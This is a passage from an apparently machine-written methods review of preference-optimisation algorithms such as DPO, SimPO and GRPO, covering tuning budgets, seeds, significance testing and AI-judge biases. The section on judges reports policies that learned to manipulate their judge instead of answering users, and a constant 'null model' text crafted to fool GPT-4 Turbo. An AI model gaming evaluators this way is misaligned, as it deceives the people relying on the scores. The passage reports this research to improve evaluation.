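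At 8 billion parameters, someone tuning for chat would choose a learning rate ten times lower than someone tuning for tasks with fixed answers. A comparison should therefore state what "the best DPO model" is best for. Several of these rates are the highest or lowest that the team tried at that size, so the best rate may be outside the range it searched.

Developers often tune a small model and use the same settings for a larger one. Mahadik and colleagues tested this by comparing the same nine settings at every model size. The best setting at 0.6 billion parameters did as well as any at 1.7 billion, but the best setting at 1.7 billion had a regret of 0.997 at 4 billion, practically the worst of the nine. Results also depended on the direction of transfer. The setting chosen at 4 billion had a regret of 0.78 at 14 billion, while the setting chosen at 14 billion had a regret of 0.25 at 4 billion.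 On the chat tests, the rankings of the nine settings were similar for the two smallest models and similar for the three largest, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. Rankings also differed between models of similar size from different families, with a correlation of −0.67 between Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B.

Changing the preference data caused equally large problems. The team reran the nine settings on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best setting on each dataset was the worst on the other.

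This result may be due more to the dataset's size than to its content. One pass over UltraFeedback's 60,000 training pairs takes about 469 updates, against 2,031 for the main dataset, so each update has to change the model more. For the two largest models, the best learning rate among the nine settings was one millionth on the main dataset and four millionths on UltraFeedback. Multiplying each rate by its number of updates gives almost the same product, 0.0020 and 0.0019. The match may be partly a coincidence, because four millionths was the highest rate in the search, and it doesn't explain why the best β also rose from 0.01 to 0.04. Training on equally large samples of both datasets would separate the effect of size from that of content.

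A short run on the target model is a better guide to which settings work best than a full run on another model. After 600 updates, about 30% of training, the ranking of settings already correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that led after 600 updates was also best at the end. Early rankings can fluctuate, though. In the UltraFeedback runs at 1.7 billion parameters, the correlation for chat tests was 0.08 after 96 updates and 0.72 after 144.

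In simulations based on the recorded runs, search methods that use earlier results to choose the next setting generally did better than random search when they had time for eight full runs on each of two machines. With time for only one run per machine, there was no detectable difference.

### The best of 27 runs

A larger tuning budget raises the best score even when the settings make no difference. Suppose that every run of a method has a true average score of 50% and that chance makes the runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance element comes mainly from the random seed, a number that fixes such things as the order of the training data. The expected best of n runs is 50 plus 2 times a constant that depends only on n. For a normal distribution, the constant is 0.85 for three runs and 2.00 for 27:

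| Number of runs | Expected best score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 51.7% |
| 9 | 53.0% |
| 27 | 54.0% |
| 100 | 55.0% |

A researcher who tries 27 settings for a new method and three for DPO should therefore expect the new method to lead by 2.3 points, even if the two are equally good. If all 30 runs come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to score highest, so the new method has a 27/30, or 90%, chance of producing the best run.

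In practice settings do matter, so the best run's score reflects both its setting and luck. Suppose the settings' true averages also have a standard deviation of 2 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the best of 27 is about 5.7 points above the mean. Half of that lead, 2.8 points, comes from the chosen setting, and the rest would disappear in a repeat.

The remedy is to use the 27 runs only to choose a setting, then train that setting again with new seeds and report the average of the new runs. If the final test problems also differ from those used to choose the setting, luck in the selection does not bias the average.

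Equal budgets without repeats still favour unstable methods, because the best of many runs depends on the spread of scores as well as their average. In Li's experiments, ORPO averaged 53.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6, and DPO averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3. If someone ran each method 27 times and reported only the best run, the expected scores would be 55.1% for ORPO and 54.3% for DPO, which would reduce the gap from about four points to less than one.

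### An equal grid for seventeen algorithms

The most ambitious attempt at equal tuning effort is *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), which compared seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. For each algorithm, the researchers chose three hyperparameters in consultation with its developers and tried three values of each, giving 27 combinations. Two of the hyperparameters were always the learning rate and the KL penalty weight, and the third depended on the algorithm.

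All the runs started from Gemma models with 2 billion parameters, one fine-tuned for each task. One task was to summarise Reddit posts and the other to give helpful and harmless answers. The reward for both came from a learned reward model, also with 2 billion parameters. For the summaries, the team also tried a rule-based reward, which combined word overlap with a reference summary and a penalty for length. They filtered the runs by word overlap and reward. They then compared the best models trained on the learned reward with the SFT model on 200 prompts. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge, some of the win rates were:

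| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpful and harmless answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, online | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| Deep Q-network | 35% | 42% |

REINFORCE, a much older and simpler algorithm than PPO, makes sampled answers more probable in proportion to their reward. The version with a baseline first subtracts the expected reward from each answer's reward. Best-of-N cloning samples several answers and trains the model to imitate the best one. A deep Q-network learns to predict the value of each possible next step.

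Spangher and colleagues name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning as consistently the best. The table supports this for DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE with a baseline. IPO did well on summaries but was no better than the SFT model on the other task, where best-of-N cloning performed about the same as PPO. With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the order within the leading group is uncertain. GRPO's 17-point lead over PPO on summaries is too large to be due to chance in the choice of prompts, though the judge's mistakes add uncertainty. The paper reports no repeated runs with different seeds.

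Grids of equal size also don't guarantee equally good tuning. In about two thirds of the winning settings listed, the learning rate was 0.0000001, the lowest in the grid, so many of the algorithms might have done better with a lower one. For PPO, the third hyperparameter was the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. Xu and colleagues had found that PPO's results depended on other choices, including a large batch and a slowly updated reference model. A grid of 27 settings that leaves these out may miss a good PPO run.

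The search was probably larger than the paper describes. Seventeen algorithms with 27 settings each, tested on three combinations of task and reward, make 1,377 runs, fewer than half the reported number. Some of the winning learning rates, such as 0.0000005, are missing from the stated grid. If some algorithms got more of the extra runs than others, the tuning budgets were unequal.

Replacing the rule-based reward with the learned one on the same summaries also changed the best learning rate for six of the 16 algorithms listed. The learned reward was easy to exploit. Some models received high rewards while repeating the same output, and one of the paper's examples of a bad summary is the fragment "increa" repeated over and over.

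"DPO" here means online DPO, so its high ranking is weak evidence about standard DPO on fixed pairs. The team also warns that a model with 2 billion parameters may not behave like the larger ones that companies deploy. In this study, simple algorithms competed well with PPO on small models with this grid, but the results don't establish a ranking for a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Nineteen tests against DPO

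Li used the same settings for all 20 DPO variants instead of tuning each one with equal effort. Testing 19 of them against plain DPO on GSM8K calls for a stricter significance threshold than a single test would.

A p-value below 0.05 counts as significant by convention, and a test comparing two equally good methods produces one 5% of the time. If 19 variants were all exactly as good as DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction limits that chance to at most 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/19, or 0.0026.

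Only SimPO passed this threshold, and it was worse than DPO. These are the five variants with the smallest p-values:

| Variant | Average score | Difference from DPO | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SPPO | 52.6% | +2.8 | 0.052 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it only limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. Applied to Li's p-values, it also leaves only SimPO significantly different from DPO. So the finding that no variant significantly beat DPO does not depend on an unusually strict correction.

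Li goes further and calls the gains from changing the loss negligible, at about one percentage point. The data can't support that. The estimated gains of the four best variants range from 2.6 to 4.1 points, and four of the 19 p-values are below 0.05, when about one would be expected by chance alone. All the comparisons share the same five DPO runs, so an unlucky set of runs could have made several variants look good at once. But it is at least as likely that some of the differences are real.

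The study had little chance of confirming a small gain. According to an appendix, five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one point. But if the standard deviation across runs is 2 points, only a difference of about 7 points would have that chance of being detected at the corrected threshold. A true gain of one point would reach significance only about 1% of the time.

ORPO was the most promising variant, so a follow-up study could train ORPO and DPO five more times each. The researcher would then test only that pair, using the new runs alone and the ordinary significance threshold of 0.05. Based on Li's timings, the ten runs would take at most four or five hours on one graphics processor.

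Li sees a parallel with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. GANs also have many variants, each with its own loss. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared these variants in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), and Li cites their finding that most did not significantly outperform the original GAN under controlled conditions. The parallel is good reason to doubt claims for new losses, though failing to find a significant gain does not show that there is none.

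### SimPO's settings

An unsuitable β may explain SimPO's poor result. Li's table of settings lists a β of 0.1 and a margin γ of 0.5 for SimPO. The documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, says β is typically between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO. ModelScope's *Best Practices for SimPO Algorithm* gives the same range for β and a range of 0.5 to 1.5 for γ. So Li's γ was within the usual range, but the β was at least 20 times smaller than usual.

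Elsewhere Li writes that the 20 variants used their published default settings. This contradicts the table for SimPO, and Li's released configuration files should show which is correct.

A small β can set SimPO's margin so high that almost no pair will reach it. SimPO's loss for a pair is −log σ(βΔ − γ), where Δ is the winner's average log-probability per token minus the loser's, so the winner reaches the margin when Δ equals γ/β. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, that happens at Δ = 0.25, when the winner's typical token is about 1.3 times as probable as the loser's. With β = 0.1 and the same γ, Δ has to reach 5, which means the winner's typical token must be about 148 times as probable.

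The loss therefore barely distinguishes between pairs that the model has learned and pairs that it hasn't. A pair's weight in the update is σ(γ − βΔ). With β = 2, the weight falls from 0.62 to 0.18 as Δ rises from 0 to 1. With β = 0.1, it falls only to 0.60, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart long after the model ranks them correctly. AdamW, the optimiser Li used, rescales updates and so mostly cancels a constant factor in the loss, but it can't restore the difference in weight between pairs. Li's training curves for the 0.5-billion-parameter model fit this account, since SimPO's loss on held-out pairs stayed flat.

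If the table is right, the result shows that SimPO does badly at a β its users would not choose, not that it is worse than DPO. Still, β probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the listed β is the same for every model size and SimPO had the highest strict score at 7 billion parameters. Testing β = 2 with five runs at 1.5 billion parameters would take little more than an hour on one graphics processor.

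Li defends the lack of tuning by arguing that most users rely on default settings and that tuning 20 variants would take a lot of compute. Both points are reasonable, but the study therefore compares untuned methods. Gorbatovski and colleagues' results for ORPO and ASFT show how much tuning β alone can improve performance.

### Seeds that changed nothing

Runs with different seeds should differ at least in the order of the training data. Li found that most of the study's offline runs did not. The component that shuffles the data had its own seed, which defaulted to 0, and Li's code never passed the run's seed to it. Three DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters all scored exactly 51.18%. A table would have shown three seeds with a standard deviation of zero, suggesting perfect stability when the same run had been counted three times. Li deserves credit for publishing the error, which may affect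 other projects that use the same component.

After fixing the code, Li trained five methods again at this size with three seeds each:

| Method | Before the fix | After the fix, three seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 54.7% | 53.9%, 55.2%, 54.0% |
| IPO | 52.4% | 52.5%, 52.2%, 52.0% |
| KTO | 51.7% | 51.3%, 53.2%, 48.9% |
| DPO | 51.2% | 49.6%, 49.4%, 48.2% |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 36.9%, 38.1%, 41.1% |

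The order of the averages stayed the same, but the original data order had happened to favour DPO and SimPO. Three seeds are also too few to measure the variation. DPO's standard deviation was 0.6 points over these three runs and 2.3 over the five runs in the study of variants, although the model and settings were nominally the same.

Li reports in an appendix that 12 of the 20 variants had exactly the same final loss with all five seeds, because of the same error. Yet in the table of results, every variant has a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. Identical models should get identical scores, because Li always picks the most probable next token when testing. The identical losses may come from runs before the fix. If they come from the runs in the table, something other than the training seed caused the variation in scores, and the p-values are weaker evidence than they seem.

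### Does the ranking reverse with size?

Li's most striking claim is that the ranking of methods reverses between 3 and 7 billion parameters. SimPO goes from last to first on GSM8K, and SFT from first to last. The claim depends on whether the scoring program insists on the expected answer format (strict) or searches the text for a number (lenient):

| Method | 3 billion, strict | 3 billion, lenient | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, lenient |
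| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10.7% | 62.9% | 75.8% | – |
| SFT | 18.0% | 44.3% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 6.9% | 40.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under the lenient rule, SimPO drops from first to fourth of the five methods at 7 billion parameters, behind DPO, IPO and KTO and less than a point ahead of SFT. Its lead under the other rule therefore comes from writing answers in the right format, as Li partly acknowledges. SFT is last at this size under both rules, which makes that half of the reversal more robust.

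The 3-billion-parameter scores are a poor basis for any ranking, because SFT improved the model by more than seven points under the strict rule but made it almost 19 points worse under the lenient one. Every other method shown also lowered the lenient score, by a similar or larger amount. The testing procedure may have contributed. Li put eight worked examples in the prompt for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, which shows a model the expected format, but doesn't say how many the 3-billion-parameter model was given. The 1.5-billion-parameter models are a better starting point, because their scores under the two rules differ by less than 1.5 points. SFT led and SimPO came last under both rules.

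The 7-billion-parameter results predate the seed fix. Li lists two seeds per method, but DPO, SFT and SimPO each show a standard deviation of exactly zero, so each score effectively comes from one run. If runs vary by 2 points, SimPO's strict lead of two points over DPO could easily be chance, but its lead of more than nine points over SFT could not.

Without a full training run at 7 billion parameters, LoRA remains a possible cause alongside model size. The evidence that LoRA makes no difference is weaker than it looks. At 3 billion parameters, SimPO scored exactly 6.90% with both LoRA and full training, and SFT scored 18.04% with LoRA, exactly as in the original full training run. Two exact matches on a test of 1,319 problems are unlikely to be chance, so these runs need repeating. The training times are also odd. SFT took about 12 minutes at 3 billion parameters and 330 minutes at 7 billion,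 both on one graphics processor. A model with little more than twice the parameters should not take 27 times as long unless the runs differed in some other way, such as length or memory use.

SFT's decline, and therefore the reversal, may come from the training data rather than the loss. SFT used the solutions supplied with GSM8K, while the preference methods used pairs that the model itself had written. A 7-billion-parameter model that already solves three quarters of the problems may have little to gain from imitating the supplied solutions.

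Fixed settings also make claims about model size less reliable. Li used a learning rate of one millionth for every method at every size. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, DPO's best overall rate fell from eight millionths at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.4 millionths at 14 billion. A fixed rate can therefore be too low for a method at one size and too high at another. If the best rate changes differently for each method, a fixed rate can reverse the ranking between sizes even though the tuned methods would keep the same order. To show that size itself changes which method is best, a researcher has to tune every method at each size.

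Li also reports that the methods' ranking changes between tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, scores differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. With 5,000 problems and scores near 27%, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order on MATH is mostly noise and doesn't count as a second reversal. The small spread does suggest that training on GSM8K had little effect beyond GSM8K.

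Reversals are still plausible. Mahadik and colleagues found them among settings of a single method, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses was barely visible at 3 billion parameters but clear at 8 billion. Li's reversal needs better support, but a ranking of methods on small models is still weak evidence of how they rank on large ones.

### Entries for tuning and seeds

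A comparison table should give each method's tuning budget, the test used to choose its settings, and the number of runs its final score is based on. It should also show whether any chosen setting was at the edge of the range searched, because a wider search might then have found a better one.

| Study and method | Settings tried | Chosen on | Runs per setting | Winner at the edge? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
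| Lahlou and colleagues, ORPO | Six values of λ, three learning rates | GSM8K test problems | Not reported | Yes, lowest λ and learning rate |
| Spangher and colleagues, GRPO on summaries | 27 in the stated grid | Reward and word overlap | Not reported | Yes, lowest learning rate |
| Mahadik and colleagues, DPO at 4 billion parameters | 18 | All 11 tests | 1 | Yes, lowest β |
| Li, each variant at 1.5 billion parameters | 1 | No search | 5 | – |

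The scores of all runs, including failed ones, belong in an appendix. If a heavily tuned method has 27 published scores, a reader can calculate the expected best score from three randomly chosen runs and compare it with the best score of a method tuned with only three runs.

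## How the finished models are scored

Two methods can have the same data, starting checkpoint and tuning effort and still change places when a different judge scores them, as GRPO and online DPO did in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments. Papers on preference optimisation mostly report four kinds of score:

| Score | What it measures | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate | How often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model | The judge's mistakes, and differences that show only against another baseline |
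| Elo | Strength estimated from comparisons among many models | The same mistakes, and the effect of which models and prompts took part |
| Reward-model score | The average score that a reward model gives the answers | Flaws in the reward model that the policy has learned to exploit |
| Accuracy | The share of problems with a known answer that the model gets right | Tone, clarity and usefulness, and right answers in an unexpected format |

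On the Elo scale, a model rated D points higher than another wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, DPO gained 38 points with the best reward model, which means users would prefer the new model about 55% of the time. Each percentage point of win rate is worth more Elo when the win rate is already high. Going from 50% to 60% is worth 70 points, and going from 90% to 95% is worth 130.

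Model A may beat the baseline more often than model B does without beating B in a direct comparison. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo's preferences among three models can be inconsistent, especially when the models are about equally good. Variants of one training method usually are, so comparing them directly is worth the extra evaluations.

A rising reward-model score can be a sign of over-optimisation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model, and then trained policies against the small judges. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge. When that judge scored without reasoning first, gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same policies eventually fell. A larger judge delayed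 the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

### Winning by writing more

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible and compared these answers with its ordinary ones. The detailed answers won 64.3% of the time, while answers it was asked to keep concise won 22.9%. The model's weights were the same throughout, so a preference method that only teaches longer answers could gain many points without improving anything else.

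On the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, correcting for answer length reversed the order of two models. Before the correction, a Mistral model trained with KTO had a win rate of 33.2%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, but its answers were about 80% longer. After the correction, the KTO model had 29.7% and Claude 3 Opus had 40.4%.

The correction fits a formula to the judge's verdicts on each model:

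P(model's answer wins) = σ( q + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + d )

Here q is the model's overall advantage over the baseline, and d adjusts for how hard the prompt is. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh levels off at 1, so lengthening an already long answer adds little. φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all prompts.

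Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, so that q and d are zero, and φ is 1. When its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the formula gives it a 68% chance of winning, compared with 50% without the length term. In the GPT-4 Turbo test, the correction narrowed the range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the p-value for that improvement was 0.07.

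### What the correction assumes

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's, so it treats any advantage from length as bias. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, instead split the win rate into a part that does not depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that does, which is the amount of information in the answer. If an answer wins because it includes a step the baseline left out, the win is legitimate, but the length correction may partly discount it.

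The formula also gives length the same effect on every prompt, because each model has only one φ. But an extra paragraph may improve a travel plan and spoil the answer to a one-line factual question.

A harder problem is that length and quality can vary together. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. This useless model had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but the correction raised it to 25.9% because the formula attributed the losses to shortness. Restricting φ lowered the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. The distortion should be much smaller for an ordinary model. But if a method writes longer answers on exactly the prompts it handles best, the correction can treat some of its skill as an effect of length.

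Reward models have a length bias too. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates this bias and removes it from the scores, which raised the RewardBench results of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on average. These corrections don't account for headings, lists or a confident tone unless someone adds them to the formula.

### A constant answer with top scores

In 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues, in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), tested a "null model", a program that gives the same text in reply to every prompt. Texts that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. But a text designed to confuse the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, outscored the best verified models of the time on three popular tests:

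| Test | Null model | Best verified model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The team designed the text without using the tests' own prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, the null model's raw win rate was 76.9%, so the length correction added almost ten points to the score of an answer that no person would have chosen.

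Later judges had similar weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some nearly empty responses fooled GPT-4o up to 35% of the time and fooled two open models with more than 70 billion parameters up to 60–90% of the time. It also introduced reward models that resist these particular tricks much better.

A policy can also learn to exploit such weaknesses during training, without anyone designing an attack. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, policies trained with small judges that reasoned before scoring also earned ever higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. The team read 100 answers from one of these policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and all of them manipulated the judge instead of doing what the user had asked. Changing the judge's instructions didn't help. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, ahead of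 Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Policies built on two other models scored much lower there. Since the manipulation worked on a judge the policy had never trained against, a second AI judge is not a sufficient check, and someone has to read a sample of the answers.

Researchers can also test the judge before relying on it. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) proposes null tests for this but treats usefulness for a particular task separately. Its main study passed every null check but failed both strict tests of usefulness.

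### When the labeller and the judge share tastes

Suppose the same AI model labels the training pairs and later judges the results. On 30% of prompts, it rates answers with headings higher, while people prefer answers without them. The model trained with method A uses headings on all of those prompts. The model trained with method B fits the labels less closely and uses headings on half of those prompts. The two models' answers are otherwise equally good.

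On the prompts in question, the two methods' answers differ half the time, and the AI judge always picks A's when they do. If the other cases are split evenly, A wins 75% of comparisons on these prompts and 57.5% of all comparisons. Human judges would give A only 42.5% of all comparisons. This problem arises even though both methods trained on the same pairs.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much AI judges favour models trained on their own labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each labelled pairs of answers, and the team trained a Mistral 7B model with DPO on each set of labels. Both labellers then compared the two trained models. The leakage score is the percentage by which a model's win rate under its own labeller exceeds its average win rate under the two judges. For DPO it was 5.2%. If the two models were equally good, each would win about 52.6% of comparisons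 judged by its own labeller and 47.4% of those judged by the other.

Leakage was much stronger, at 23.6%, when the students learned by SFT from text written by the two AI models. Labels therefore pass on less of a model's taste than its writing does. But a five-point difference between judges is still larger than many published gaps between methods. With SFT, leakage fell to 8.9% when the judge was another model from the same series, and to 2.8% when it was from an older series. Leakage was lowest for questions with definite answers, such as maths. The DPO figure comes from one pair of AI models and one kind of student, so it is a rough guide to the size of the effect.

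Many of the results in earlier sections have this overlap between labeller and judge, because GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback and GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2. The overlap is most worrying when a table compares datasets with different labellers, or compares a loss that fits its labels tightly with one that tolerates labelling errors.

### Judges and their own model families

A judge may also favour models related to it, whatever the training labels were. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge one another's answers to 194 prompts. They found that a judge's support for its own family is a misleading measure of bias, because it also reflects the quality of the family's answers. Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi almost neutral, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. When they compared different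 judges on the same answers, each family got between 3.4 and 8.4 points more support from its own judge than from the others, and 6.7 on average. For comparison, the gap between neighbours in AlpacaEval's top ten was typically about one point.

The order of the answers mattered even more, with swapping the two answers changing the winner in 55.4% of cases. Choosing at random would change the winner in only half of cases, so these judges were following position. They were compressed versions of 2024 models, and newer judges may do better.

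Other results disagree about which judges are biased. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not, whereas Awuni and colleagues found a small bias for Llama. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story requirements chosen from a common list, so the sets carried no personal writing style. The models' preference for their own sets disappeared when they were not told who had made each set, and returned when a set was labelled as their own, even if the label was false.

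Bias seems to enter blind comparisons mainly through style. Awuni and colleagues' judges assigned about twice the probability to each token of text from their own model family as to each token of other text, and controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. When Li and colleagues rewrote answers to remove their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

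The simplest precaution is to hide the models' names and score the same answers again with a judge from a model family that wasn't used to label the data. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) did this, replacing GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and its method still had the highest average score. Mahadik and colleagues scored their DPO models with a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge. The judges' rankings of nine settings correlated at 0.90 or higher for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but at −0.27 for those with 0.6 billion, perhaps because the smallest models' answers were too similar to tell apart. Agreement between judges is reassuring, but they can share a bias, such as favouring long answers.

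### How many prompts a noisy judge needs

Random mistakes by a judge make real differences look smaller. Suppose model A gives the better answer on 60% of prompts, and the judge picks the wrong answer 30% of the time, regardless of which model wrote it. A's measured win rate is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

With 200 prompts, the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46/200), or about 3.5 points. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 61%, so the result is compatible with the two models being equally good. A perfect judge would have measured 60%, which is nearly three standard errors above 50%.

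An error rate of e multiplies the lead over 50% by 1 − 2e, here 0.4, while the noise stays almost the same. The number of prompts therefore has to grow by about 1/0.4², or roughly six times. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of a significant result (p < 0.05) when the true win rate is 60%:

| Judge's error rate | Measured win rate | Prompts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 60% | 190 |
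| 10% | 58% | 300 |
| 20% | 56% | 540 |
| 30% | 54% | 1,220 |
| 40% | 52% | 4,900 |

If the judge's error rate is 30%, a test with 200 prompts would detect the difference only about one time in five, and AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would detect it about three times in five. Detecting a true win rate of 55% would take 4,900 prompts. If the judge's mistakes are independent, asking it three times and taking the majority answer lowers the error rate from 30% to about 22%. Repetition doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time.

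Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to undo the shrinkage. If q₁ is the judge's accuracy when A's answer is better and q₀ its accuracy when B's is, then

true win rate = (measured win rate + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

which gives (0.54 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.6 in the example. The correction removes the bias but not the uncertainty. Dividing by 0.4 also raises the standard error from 3.5 to 8.8 points, and there is further uncertainty because q₀ and q₁ have to come from a sample that people have labelled.

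Judge errors are worse when their rate depends on which model gave the better answer. If A's answer is better on 60% of prompts, but the judge is wrong on 40% of those and on 20% of the prompts where B's is better, A's measured win rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 44%. A then appears to be the weaker model, and adding prompts only makes that false result look more certain.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test in which AI judges marked biology answers whose correctness was known. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's marking put it 12.7 points behind, because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. A simpler form of correction, which applies one set of error rates to both models, widened the false gap to 33 points. A method that used separately checked answers from each model correctly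 put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. A correction based on one model's answers may therefore not be valid for another's, so a comparison of two training methods needs checked answers from both.

### Averages that hide a reversal

Suppose method A scores 50 on chat and 60 on reasoning, and method B scores 58 on chat and 54 on reasoning. B has the higher average, 56 to 55. But if the table has two reasoning tests for every chat test, A leads by 56.7 to 55.3. The winner depends on the mix of tests, and neither average shows that A is better at reasoning and B is better at chat.

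Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared Llama 3 8B models before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. The last column here is a plain average of the four scores:

| Training | World knowledge | Following instructions | Safety | Arena-Hard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 | 30.5 |
| The same, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 | 37.5 |
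| SFT on UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 | 30.4 |
| The same, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 | 30.8 |

Both averages rose even though world knowledge fell by 1.8 points each time, well beyond its margin of error of about half a point. Arena-Hard dominates the Magpie average because its scores vary much more than the others. Dividing each score by its spread would prevent this, but the average would still hide the drop in world knowledge.

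A chat judge may barely penalise a loss of factual accuracy. When Feuer and colleagues changed one important fact in each of a model's answers, its Arena-Hard score fell by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone, with the facts unchanged, lowered it by 96%. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model, and a stronger one may catch more errors. Chat and fixed-answer tests also favoured different DPO settings in Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, so the two kinds of score need separate columns.

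### What to state about a score

Decoding settings, which control how the model picks its words, are easy to leave out. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several DPO variants, gives them in full for AlpacaEval: a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.1 and at most 4,096 new tokens. A top-p of 0.1 limits each choice to the few most probable tokens, so the answers hardly vary. At a higher top-p, a model that spreads its probability widely would pick odd tokens more often, and could lose to a model whose training had concentrated probability on fewer tokens. A low token limit would cut off the longest answers and penalise the method that produces them.

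The entry for a single win rate could look like this, with invented results:

| What to state | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Judge and version | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, standard AlpacaEval instructions, both answer orders; GPT-5-mini labelled the training pairs |
| Baseline | The SFT checkpoint that all methods started from |
| Prompt set | AlpacaEval, 805 prompts |
| Average answer length | 410 tokens, against 360 for the baseline |
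| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9, at most 4,096 tokens |
| Win rate and uncertainty | 58.0% raw (95% interval 54.6–61.4%), 55.1% length-controlled |

This interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Including variation between training runs would widen it, and the judge's systematic errors could shift it up or down.

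## A controlled comparison and the table it should report

The three questions a comparison can address need different experimental designs, because a confound in one may be a fair advantage in another. A better starting checkpoint confounds a test of two losses, but in a test of two recipes it is part of what the developer is choosing.

| Question | Keep the same | Change | Tune afresh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
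| Does this component help? | Starting checkpoint, prompts, answers, labels, number of updates, scoring | One component | Only settings whose meaning the change alters, such as β |
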